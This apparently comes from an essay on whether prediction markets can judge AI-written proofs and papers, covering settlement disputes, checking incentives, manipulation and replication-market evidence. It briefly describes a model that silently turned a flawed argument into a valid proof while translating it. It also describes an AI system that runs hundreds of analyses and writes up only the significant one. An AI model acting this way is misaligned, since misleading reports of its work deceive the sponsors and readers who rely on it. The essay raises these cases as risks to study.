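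In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The token holders settled it as "yes", although the two governments had signed nothing. Polymarket admitted that the outcome went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds. Traders who had the facts right lost their money, even though those facts were public and simple.

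A few months later, more than $200 million in trades depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers that many news outlets described as a suit. The rules called for a consensus of credible reporting, yet the market settled as "no". The dispute was over what counts as a suit, since everyone could see what he wore. Contracts on research can lead to the same dispute when they use terms like "replicates", "major gap" or "important result" without defining them.

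A sponsor might want a language model to apply the rules, since a model has no tokens to protect and can read every document. In exchanges that Bastounis and colleagues published, they told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mismatch in the Navier-Stokes lemma. In less than four minutes, it found that one document used four derivatives and the other five, and pointed to the relevant lines in both. But the same model had turned the flawed factorisation into a valid proof. A model that repairs an argument while translating it would lead a sponsor to accept the flawed original as sound.

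The wording of the request also differed. In the Navier-Stokes case, the researchers said they were concerned about the lemma and asked for discrepancies. In the other case, they asked only for a translation. If traders can influence what a settlement model is asked, those betting on "flawed" will want it to look for errors, while those betting on "correct" will want a translation that compiles. A sponsor should therefore fix the exact wording of the request before trading opens. The sponsor could also require the model to name the faulty step, because a judge that gives only a verdict can be right for the wrong reason, as the flawed solutions collected by Recchia and colleagues showed. An expert or a proof checker can then examine that step.

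### Settling on something countable

A sponsor can avoid most disputes by settling contracts on a number. In 2025, *AI Safety Research Futarchy* opened markets on projects proposed for MARS, a mentorship programme for people new to AI alignment research, in order to choose the projects that would do best. No one can directly measure how much a project contributes to safety, so the contracts settled on measurable proxies for success.

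Proxies of this kind are easy to settle, but they leave uncertainty about whether the research is good. Suppose a contract pays if a paper has at least ten citations after a year. Anyone can count the citations, and traders may forecast the count well. But a paper with a serious error can reach ten if other researchers cite it to correct it, and a sound paper on an unfashionable topic may get only three. If half of all papers are good, and 80 per cent of good papers and 40 per cent of poor ones reach ten citations, a paper that reaches ten has a two-in-three chance of being good. The organisers could be no more certain than that even if traders predicted perfectly which papers would reach ten.

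For choosing between student projects, two in three may be useful, since the organisers have to pick something and a bad choice wastes only a few months of work. The same contract would be a poor way to decide whether a safety method works. A sponsor would do better to find a proxy closer to that claim, such as whether an independent team can reproduce the main measurement on a model the authors never tested.

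## Whether checking pays, and who can push the price

Even with a reliable settlement rule, traders need a reason to read the solution. A fatal gap in a 200-page proof affects the price only if a trader finds it before the contracts settle, and finding it may take weeks. She will do the work only if she expects to earn more than it costs her.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a solution trades at p, a trader agrees with that price, and she can find out for certain whether the solution is correct. With probability p she finds that it is, and raises the price almost to 1. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule this earns her b ln(1/p), where b is the liquidity parameter. With probability 1 − p she finds that it is wrong, lowers the price almost to 0, and earns b ln(1/(1 − p)). On average she earns b times H(p), where

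H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is largest at a price of 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and falls to zero as the price approaches 0 or 1. If the sponsor settles only a randomly chosen share q of the contracts and refunds the other bets, the average falls to q b H(p). The trader therefore checks when

q b H(p) > c

where c is what the check costs her. The table shows the b at which she breaks even if the check costs 2,000 dollars and every contract settles, with the payment she would then receive in each case.

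| Price | b needed | Payment if correct | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 6,200 | 650 | 14,200 |
| 0.99 | 35,700 | 360 | 164,500 |
| 0.999 | 253,000 | 250 | 1,747,000 |

If the sponsor audits only one solution in twenty, every figure in the table becomes twenty times larger.

Traders thus have the least reason to check the solutions they already trust. The payment for finding an error grows as the price rises, but the chance of finding one falls faster. With b at 2,900 dollars, a check earns 2,000 dollars on average at a price of 0.5 and only about 160 dollars at 0.99. Markets on proofs from an AI system with a good record would open near 0.99, and traders would leave most of those proofs unread.

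The market also doesn't make checking cheaper. The market maker loses whatever the trader wins, so a sponsor who sets b just high enough to make a 2,000-dollar check worthwhile pays 2,000 dollars on average, the same as if she had hired the checker directly. Her cost is that low only if she opens the market at the probability traders already believe. If she opens at 0.5 with b at 253,000 dollars, and everybody already knows that the solution is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, she pays the first traders about 173,000 dollars on average just to move the price to 0.999.

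A market saves money only by finding whoever can check most cheaply. A mathematician who has proved a similar lemma might need only an afternoon, worth 300 dollars to her, and the sponsor doesn't have to know that she exists. But if the price is 0.90 and b is 6,200 dollars, the sponsor pays her 2,000 dollars on average, which is 1,700 more than her time is worth. A b of about 920 dollars would have been enough to cover her time. The sponsor could start with a low b and raise it a little each day until somebody trades. Someone who can check cheaply would then be tempted to wait for a larger payment, at the risk that someone else trades first.

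### Mistakes, caution and competition

The inequality assumes a single checker who is never wrong and cares only about her average winnings. If her verdict is instead right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the solution is correct, the b she needs rises from 6,200 to about 9,700 dollars at a price of 0.90, and from 35,700 to about 78,000 dollars at 0.99. At 0.99, a solution she judges wrong is still 84 per cent likely to be correct, because mistaken verdicts are more common than wrong solutions.

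Language models could reduce the cost of a check. If a model can do one for 20 dollars, every b in the table falls by a factor of 100, and traders would probably check everything this way. But the price would soon reflect the results, and only a more expensive check could find the remaining gaps.

Most people also dislike risk. At a price of 0.999, a checker who breaks even on average loses about 1,750 dollars in 999 checks out of 1,000 and wins about 1.7 million dollars in the other. She needs capital too. If she finds a gap in a proof that trades at 0.90, and b is 6,200 dollars, lowering the price to 0.01 takes a deposit of about 28,000 dollars. A firm that checks thousands of proofs could bear the risk and the deposit more easily than a lone expert. Siemroth models election markets in which traders choose how much effort to spend on information, and finds that a few well-funded traders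 can move the price in the right direction.

Competition can discourage checking as well. Suppose a check costs 2,000 dollars, the first person to finish one earns 3,000 on average, and two people are equally likely to finish first. Each loses 500 dollars on average if both check, while a person who checks alone gains 1,000. If both weigh these outcomes without knowing what the other will do, each checks two times in three, and the proof goes unchecked one time in nine.

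Doubting a trusted solution makes checking it more worthwhile. A trader who thinks the price is too high can profit by selling without checking. Checking adds b times H of her own estimate to her expected winnings, whatever the market price is. If she has reason to put a proof at 0.90 while it trades at 0.99, a b of $6,200 is enough to justify the check, compared with $35,700 if she agreed with the market. Trusted solutions may therefore get some scrutiny from people who distrust them, if those people have money to bet.

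### The verifier's dilemma

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a general form of this problem in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out, so nobody would try, and prices would have no information to reflect. They concluded that prices must stay partly wrong so that informed traders can profit from people who trade for other reasons. In a subsidised research market, the sponsor supplies some of the money that informed traders would otherwise win from those people.

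Blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers keep without a central authority, face the same problem when participants have to check each other's computations. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named it the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer* (2015). When a check takes real effort, a rational participant is tempted to accept the result unchecked. *opML* (2024), a design for verifying the output of machine-learning models on a blockchain, describes how checking becomes pointless when nobody cheats, so participants stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

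Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the submitter and the checkers are all honest every time. The proof assumes that checkers can report only success or failure, that honest work always passes, and that checking takes effort. If all the work were honest, a checker who reported "success" without looking would receive the same payment and save the effort. Penalties can make cheating rarer but can't eliminate it.

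*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models systems that accept batches of transactions unless somebody challenges them within about a week. Whoever submits a batch puts up a stake, and a successful challenger receives half of it. In one example, a check costs a twenty-fourth of the stake, so a checker breaks even only if one batch in twelve is dishonest.

The dilemma is milder in research because AI systems make unintended mistakes, so errors would remain even if checking deterred every cheat. As the systems improve, though, checkers will have fewer errors to find and less reason to look. A developer that expects nobody to check its proofs also has less reason to filter out the bad ones.

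### Planted errors and bounties

One remedy is to make sure there are always errors to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, propose this for TrueBit, a system in which strangers do computations for each other. They reject paying people just to check, because nothing shows that a paid checker has looked. They also reject paying only for errors found, because people won't search for errors they don't expect to find. Instead, TrueBit occasionally forces the person doing a computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it.

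A sponsor could do the same with proofs. Suppose one manuscript in a thousand is wrong, and she adds enough altered copies to raise that to one in ten. If traders can't tell which copies she has altered, the fair opening price falls from 0.999 to 0.90, and the b needed to pay for a 2,000-dollar check falls from 253,000 to 6,200. She knows the altered copies are wrong, so she can settle their contracts without an audit and reveal afterwards which they were.

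The sponsor pays slightly more on average for each genuine manuscript, because the checker still has to earn 2,000 dollars and about one check in ten now goes to an altered copy. But the checker now wins a moderate sum fairly often and no longer depends on an enormous one she may never receive.

Planted errors also have weaknesses. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of such large prizes TrueBit's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to collect them without checking. A trader might compare a manuscript with an earlier version online, or pay whoever altered it for a hint. Landis adds that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may examine only those participants' work. A sponsor's altered copies also contain only errors that people know how to insert, as do Leike's tests of judges.

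Landis also considers hidden rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a checker finds only by searching properly and can collect even when the work is correct. These would be hard to design for a proof, because a program could find a marker phrase hidden in step 57 without following the argument. The reward would have to depend on understanding the step. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) would replace planted errors with a record of each stage of the computation. The record also contains the checker's private secret, so that she can't copy someone else's, but reading an informal proof leaves no such record.

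According to Zhao and colleagues, planted errors work well against lazy checkers but not against malicious ones when the checkers' reports take a lot of work to verify. The usual solution is to appeal to a trusted higher authority or hold another vote. Their own scheme combines planted items with peer prediction, so it still depends on the other checkers being honest.

An ordinary bounty pays a fixed sum to whoever shows that a solution is wrong. To cover a 2,000-dollar check, the bounty has to be 20,000 dollars if the solution is 90 per cent likely to be correct, and 200,000 dollars if it is 99 per cent likely. Both sums are somewhat more than the market pays for the same discovery, because the bounty pays nothing to a checker who finds no error. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, since perhaps nobody checked the solution. In a market, a checker who finds no error can earn a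 little by raising the price, and other people can see that she raised it.

Some platforms pay people who successfully dispute wrong settlements. *Augur* (2015) describes a betting platform on which owners of its digital token decide outcomes. They can dispute a proposed outcome by staking more tokens on another, and the platform sizes the stakes to give successful disputers a fixed rate of return. If that rate were 40 per cent, someone who spent 2,000 dollars on checking would have to stake at least 5,000 dollars to cover her costs. Token holders still make the final decision, so she also has to expect them to agree with her.

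### A developer that wants its proof believed

Traders may also profit outside the market from a high price. An AI company about to sell stock could earn far more from public confidence in its proof than it would lose by betting on the proof. Suppose the proof is 60 per cent likely to be correct, the market opens at 0.60, and b is 1,000 dollars. The company can raise the price to 0.99 with a deposit of about 3,700 dollars and will lose about 1,175 dollars on average.

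Hanson has long argued that manipulators make prices more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a standard model of trading. The manipulator loses satisfaction in proportion to the squared distance between the market price and a target price. Other traders know the target's average but not its exact value. They subtract the average push from what they observe, so the average push has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part acts like an uninformed trader's bets, from which better-informed traders can profit. When that part grows, so do the rewards for gathering information, and the average accuracy of prices can improve. An earlier account of the model, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and can choose how much effort to spend on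 information.

In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concedes that a particular manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. His claim is about the average across all occasions when somebody might have wanted to manipulate. The possibility of manipulation attracts traders who expect to profit from manipulators, and those traders do more research. He calls this a reasonable presumption but doesn't guarantee it.

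How much research traders do depends on what it costs. Suppose the price jumps from 0.60 to 0.99, and traders think the buyer is equally likely to be the company or an honest reader who is 99 per cent sure that the proof is correct. They should then put the chance that it is correct at about 0.80, halfway between the two prices. With b at 1,000 dollars, a check is worth about 510 dollars to the next trader, compared with 56 dollars if she were certain that the buyer was honest.

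If the check costs 100 dollars, the suspicion of manipulation makes it worth doing. The trader finds out whether the proof is correct, and the price moves close to 0 or 1. If the check costs 2,000 dollars, she skips it and lowers the price to 0.80, which earns her an expected profit of about 440 dollars without reading the proof. Nobody then has a reason to move the price further. If the buyer was the company, it has still gained 20 percentage points. If the buyer was an honest reader, the trader's suspicion keeps the price from fully reflecting what the reader learned. A price of 0.80 is right on average over the two cases, but it is less useful for a decision about this particular proof than the price in a market without manipulation.

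The sponsor could raise b until a 2,000-dollar check pays, which takes about 3,900 dollars here. The company's average loss would then rise to about 4,600 dollars, which is still small for a company with millions at stake. Hanson and Oprea's argument is therefore stronger for solutions that traders can test in an afternoon than for those that need months of expert reading. The market would offer little protection for a policy or safety plan that nobody can test before settlement.

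### Experiments with manipulators

Early experiments supported Hanson. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes one from 2006 in which Hanson and colleagues paid some traders a bonus for high prices. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, manipulators tried to move prices to influence people who used them to make forecasts, but the researchers found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

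Deck and colleagues suspected that those manipulators had been too weak, since they lost money when they traded badly. In their own experiment, eight traders bet on whether an event was "black" or "white", and each received a hint that was right two times in three. In 16 of 20 rounds, they were joined by a manipulator who knew the answer and held a third of all the money in the market. The experimenters paid her only for how much the observers staked on the wrong event, not for her trades.

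Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price a perfect reasoner would have set from all the hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, though the offers nobody had accepted still carried useful information. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session under each set of conditions. Still, a rich company that cares only about what observers believe would be in much the same position as the manipulators.

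In all these experiments, the organisers gave the traders their information. The traders could discount a suspicious price, but they couldn't investigate further in response, as Hanson's theory predicts they would. The experiments therefore show how people interpret suspicious prices, but not whether a manipulator would attract more people to check a difficult proof.

The largest field experiment is less favourable to Hanson. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in markets on Manifold. They raised the price by five percentage points in about a third of 817 markets, lowered it by five in another third, and left the rest alone. The initial gap of 10 points between the raised and lowered markets shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Each bet cost at most 200 units of the site's currency, equivalent to two dollars,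 because the researchers excluded markets that would have cost more to move.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and mostly used play money. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that small pushes may last because they leave the price plausible, so traders might resist a jump to 0.99 more strongly. The pushes faded faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and where another forecasting site, Metaculus, hosted the same question. Traders with an outside estimate have less need to learn from the price. A market on an obscure proof would have few traders and no outside estimate, unless someone could produce one easily.

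### Pushing the result

A manipulator who can influence how a contract settles can profit without misleading other traders. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price rises over five minutes. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the five minutes end to push its price above where it started. After the contract launched in February 2026, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 per cent. Part of each price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the orders carried no information about Bitcoin's value.

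Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of the five-minute periods with the most unusual last-second orders. In normal periods, a side priced at a 90 per cent chance or higher just before the end lost only 1 per cent of the time. When unusual orders pushed against such a side, it lost 34 per cent of the time. The researchers had no direct evidence of intent, but they inferred from trading profits that 821 of about 243,000 accounts likely belonged to manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

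In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging window to the final 60 seconds. With that window, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in suspicious periods. They made about $8,000 in 79 days afterwards. Any group selected for its past winnings would probably do worse later, but the surge of last-second orders also largely disappeared.

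Hanson and Oprea's argument does not apply here, because it relies on manipulators losing their bets. Someone who makes Bitcoin rise for ten seconds wins the bet, even against a trader who correctly judged that it should fall.

Research contracts can offer the same opportunity. Suppose a trader has bought 5,000 contracts, at 40 cents each, on a paper reaching ten citations, and the paper has eight shortly before the deadline. If she can persuade two colleagues to cite it, she collects 5,000 dollars for the 2,000 she spent. A sponsor could make this much less attractive by having each contract pay one cent per citation, up to a hundred, so the two extra citations would earn her only 100 dollars. If a panel settles the contracts, the sponsor can draw its members by lot after trading closes, which leaves traders less time to lobby them. If Lean settles them, traders can influence almost nothing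 once the sponsor has fixed the formal statement, because the program's result doesn't depend on who owns the contracts.

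## How well markets have judged research so far

Since 2012, researchers have bet on whether published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences would give the same result if another team repeated them. These replication markets are good evidence on whether traders can spot wrong results, because a new experiment settles the contracts, rather than a panel whose opinion traders would have to guess.

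### Four replication markets

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets alongside a project that repeated studies from three leading psychology journals. They opened two-week markets on 23 studies in November 2012 and on another 21 in October 2014. The first set had 47 active traders and the second had 45, ranging from graduate students to professors. Each received $100 to trade with, and nobody could bet on a study they were helping to repeat. Before trading, participants also answered a survey about how likely each study was to replicate.

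A study counted as replicated if the new experiment found an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large in the data if there is no real effect. Of the 41 studies that other teams had finished repeating, 16 replicated. If a price above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the study would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71 per cent. The average survey answer was right about 23 of 40. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who claimed more expertise, the survey was right about only 20.

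Three similar projects followed. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) covered 18 experiments from two leading economics journals. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, Forsell and colleagues (2019) asked psychologists about 24 findings that many laboratories were repeating together. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

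*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined the four projects, leaving out one psychology study that had no survey answers. In all four, traders bought contracts from an automated market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule, and the organisers later exchanged the traders' winnings for money. The last column of the table shows the score for giving every finding the same answer, either "yes" or "no", whichever turned out better.

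| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated (%) | Markets right (%) | Survey right (%) | Same answer every time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 37.5 | 70 | 58 | 62.5 |
| Economics journals | 18 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46 | 75 | 67 | 54 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62 | 86 | 86 | 62 |
| All four | 103 | 49 | 73 | 66 | 51 |

In economics, the markets did no better than someone who expected every finding to replicate. Across all four projects, the markets were right about 75 findings and the survey about 68, a difference that could easily be chance. But if a replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0, market prices were off by 0.38 on average and the survey by 0.42, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The traders were also too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when only 49 per cent of the findings replicated.

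### How many wrong results the traders caught

The overall score hides a large difference between the two kinds of verdict.

| Closing price | Replicated | Failed to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 47 | 25 |
| Below 0.5 | 3 | 28 |

Traders were right 90 per cent of the time when they expected a finding to fail, but only 65 per cent of the time when they expected it to replicate. Prices closed below 0.5, indicating expected failure, for 28 of the 53 findings that failed. The survey correctly predicted 20 of those failures. Gordon and colleagues point out that some failures may be due to the replications rather than the original findings. The psychology and economics projects used samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size about nine times in ten, but published effects are often exaggerated, and a smaller real effect is easier to miss.

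If 50 of 1,000 AI-written papers were wrong, and traders could tell right from wrong as well as they did here, they would flag about 26 of the wrong papers and 57 of the 950 correct ones. About 24 of the 917 unflagged papers would be wrong, so a reader who relied only on unflagged papers would reduce her error rate from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent. A sponsor who can afford 83 audits would gain much more. She would find about 26 errors by auditing the flagged papers, compared with about four by auditing 83 papers at random.

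### What the traders had to go on

Traders may have achieved these scores without studying the experiments closely. Gordon and colleagues report that about 74 per cent of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28 per cent of the others (16 of 57). Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets. Market prices still contained some additional information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for this simple rule. Part of the difference may be because a price can express degrees of confidence.

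An earlier reanalysis of the psychology markets, Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, found that the rule was right about 26 of 41 studies. By its count, which differs by one from the published total, the first set of markets was right about 20 of 22 studies and the second about only 10 of 19. The first set included 15 studies with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05, and the second only six. Traders may have done better in the first set simply because many of its studies were visibly weak.

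The traders also had little incentive to dig deeper. A trader with $100 to spread over 21 or 23 studies had less than five dollars for each, and the inequality in the previous section implies that nobody would spend days reading a paper for that. In the pooled data, 65 per cent of the improvement in prices came in the first hour of trading, which suggests that traders mostly acted on what they already believed. They had all just answered a survey on the same studies. The four projects therefore show how well researchers' quick impressions predict replications, but provide little evidence of how many errors a market could find if it paid traders enough to check thoroughly.

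### Choosing what to replicate by price

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used market prices to choose which experiments to repeat. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on 41 online experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Bets on those two paid 8.5 (17/2) times the usual amount, a correction that Chen and colleagues derived for decision markets. This gave traders a reason to price the middle group carefully too.

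Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. Someone who believed the first group and dismissed the second would have been right 18 times out of 24, but these were the experiments traders felt surest about. A sponsor who rejected the lowest-priced work would still have thrown out four sound results.

The weakest recent results come from Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Students at the University of Hong Kong repeated 28 well-known experiments on social psychology and decision making. Two rounds of markets, in 2019 and 2020, had 64 and 50 traders, with $50 each. The traders predicted that 70 per cent of the experiments would replicate, but only 57 per cent did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence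 interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Eight of the contracts depended on several statistical tests at once, which made them harder to judge. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets should complement replications and can't replace them.

All three projects whose stakes and trader numbers are known provided about $200 per experiment, divided among dozens of traders. A sponsor who wants traders to read more carefully would have to test whether larger stakes help.

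### The SCORE programme

SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried forecasting on a much larger scale. It aimed to score a large number of social science claims on how likely each was to hold up (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates with a formula.

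The two teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared these forecasts with 37 independent replications. The markets were right 73 per cent of the time and the discussion groups 68 per cent. Depending on how the researchers calculated the score, the markets' accuracy ranged from 68 to 76 per cent and the discussion groups' from 59 to 78 per cent. With only 37 replications, chance could move either figure by about 14 points, so the results don't show which method is better. But they show that markets can cover thousands of papers without an obvious loss of accuracy compared with the earlier projects.

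There are also few results to test such forecasts against. The 37 replications covered about one paper in 80. SCORE as a whole produced more, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Of the claims, 55 per cent replicated. The figure by paper was 49 per cent, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), an announcement from the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated the replications. A sponsor who writes a contract on whether "the paper replicates" would have to decide which of its claims count.

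Other SCORE teams tested the same literature in two ways. One reran each paper's analysis on the original data and got at least approximately the same result for 74 per cent of 143 papers. Another gave the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, who could choose their own methods, and 74 per cent of their analyses reached the original conclusion. These measures of quality were only weakly related to one another and to replication. A contract on replication is therefore a poor substitute for one on whether the analysis was sound, even if its price forecasts replication well.

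A price on replication also implies a probability that the effect is real. Suppose a real effect shows up in a replication nine times in ten, and a spurious one appears in the expected direction one time in 40. If t is the chance that the effect is real, the chance of a successful replication is 0.9t + 0.025(1 − t). A price of 0.55 then implies that t is 0.60. A successful replication raises t to 98 per cent, and a failed one lowers it to 13 per cent. Dreber and colleagues made this calculation for each study in their markets, using its sample size. They estimated that the typical hypothesis had a 9 per cent chance of being true before the original researchers tested it, and a 56 per cent chance after the first positive result.

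### Would these cues work on AI-written research?

Traders in replication markets could consider a study's p-value, its sample size and whether its conclusion was surprising. These cues work partly because people can run small studies cheaply and publish them easily if the results are striking, so small samples, p-values just below 0.05 and surprising claims often go together in published studies.

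An AI-written experimental paper also reports a p-value, but the number means less if the system has tried many analyses. When there is no real effect, one analysis in 200 gives a p-value below 0.005 by chance. A system that runs 500 independent analyses has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such result, and it can write a convincing paper about only that one. People do this too, but on a smaller scale, because every extra analysis takes them time. To make the p-value useful again, a sponsor could require the system to register its analysis in advance or submit a complete log of the analyses it ran.

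Proofs have no p-values or sample sizes, and how surprising a result is can mislead traders. A trader who marked down surprising results would have misjudged both Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes, but Masullo's draft had problems. Alpöge's counterexample was correct, even though it contradicted a claim that had a fair amount of evidence behind it.

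Traders still have some cues, such as how many of the system's earlier proofs survived checking and whether the paper comes with Lean code that states its main theorem. The system's track record gives all its proofs the same starting price, so it can't identify the bad ones. Lean code is useful because it brings the trader close to an actual check. Without code, a trader may have only the argument itself to rely on. The replication markets don't show whether traders would be good at reading arguments, because they paid too little for that kind of work.

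### Forecasting when a problem will be solved

People also bet on famous open problems, but most of these forecasts are about when someone will find a solution, not whether a particular solution is correct. Whether the underlying claim is true is a third question. On 20 November 2026, traders could have been almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but that would not have helped them distinguish Alpöge's proof from Masullo's flawed draft.

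Forecasts of when the proof would appear were badly wrong. According to thezvi, the projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and was still 2035 just before the announcement. thezvi adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers regularly, so the site's active users probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. The same post quotes the mathematician Tao as suggesting "maybe 2050" about five weeks before the proof appeared.

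One person predicted almost exactly when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. Their social media post from July, written as a story, sets the date as 21 November 2026, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof. The story also has the halting problem and Gödel's theorem overturned the following February. So many people posted predictions that someone was likely to come close by luck, and the rest of the story gives little reason to trust its author's next forecast.

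Matt Schwartz's winning bet on a proof by the end of 2026 shows how far such odds can differ from other forecasts. In December 2024, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet $200 against him at even odds. Those terms were fair only if the chance of a proof within two years was 50 per cent, far above what most people then believed. If a market had offered "yes" contracts at, for example, 5 cents each, Litt could have protected himself by buying 220 of them for $11. He would then have gained about $9 after paying Schwartz if there was a proof, or $189 if there was not.

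The Riemann proof then changed the market price for another problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. In The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts at the research firm K33 compare the problem to a large Sudoku puzzle, which is much easier to check than to fill in.

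Within about a week, real-money contracts on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 cents to more than 50. For a trader who follows probability theory, that means the Riemann proof was at least 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be settled by then as if it won't. thezvi calls the jump an overreaction but thinks the original price was too low.

Traders gave a 16 per cent chance that someone would have a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away. If the chance by the end of 2027 was 50 per cent, the chance of a solution during 2027 was about 40 per cent if the problem was still unsolved when the year began. The implied daily chance was roughly three times as high in the last weeks of 2026 as in the following year. That is strange, but it would make sense if traders suspected that somebody already had an unpublished proof. Or they may have reacted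 to the news without comparing the contracts' prices. The problem was still unsolved on 27 November, according to The Block.

None of these prices depended on anyone reading a proof of P versus NP. If somebody posts one, traders will instead have to judge whether it is correct, and forecasters who are good at judging the pace of AI research may be no better than anyone else at finding a gap in the argument.

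### AI forecasters compared with people

People have so far predicted replications better than machines have. SCORE included three automated systems, including Rajtmajer's market of trading bots, which had done well on the papers it scored in an early test. In Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, the three systems matched the general pattern of human judgements moderately well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

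The Center for Open Science then launched a competition for other teams in 2025. Each team received results from past replications and estimated the chance that new claims would replicate. The organisers compared each team's Brier score with 0.25, the score for always predicting 0.5, and reported the results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts (%) | Replicated, bottom fifth (%) |
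|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 78 | 33 |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 61 | 29 |

The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, and the third used studies of health behaviour. In the third round, 46 per cent of claims replicated, compared with 52 and 55 per cent in the earlier rounds. The organisers suggest that the teams had learned to expect the higher rates, but warn that 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions. A forecaster trained on human research could make the same mistake when asked about AI-written papers, as could one trained on one AI system's papers and asked about the next system's.

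Automated and human forecasts can be roughly compared using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing scores 0.5. The median automated entry scored 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The human forecasts in Replication Markets and repliCATS both scored 0.76 on their 37 replications. The comparison is rough because people and machines judged different sets of claims and the human sample was small, but the median automated score rose between rounds by about half the gap between guessing and the human score.

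Combining human and artificial traders may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti et al., 2026) found that markets with both usually did at least as well as markets with artificial traders alone. That comparison doesn't show whether adding artificial traders improves a market of people, which a sponsor with enough human traders would want to know.

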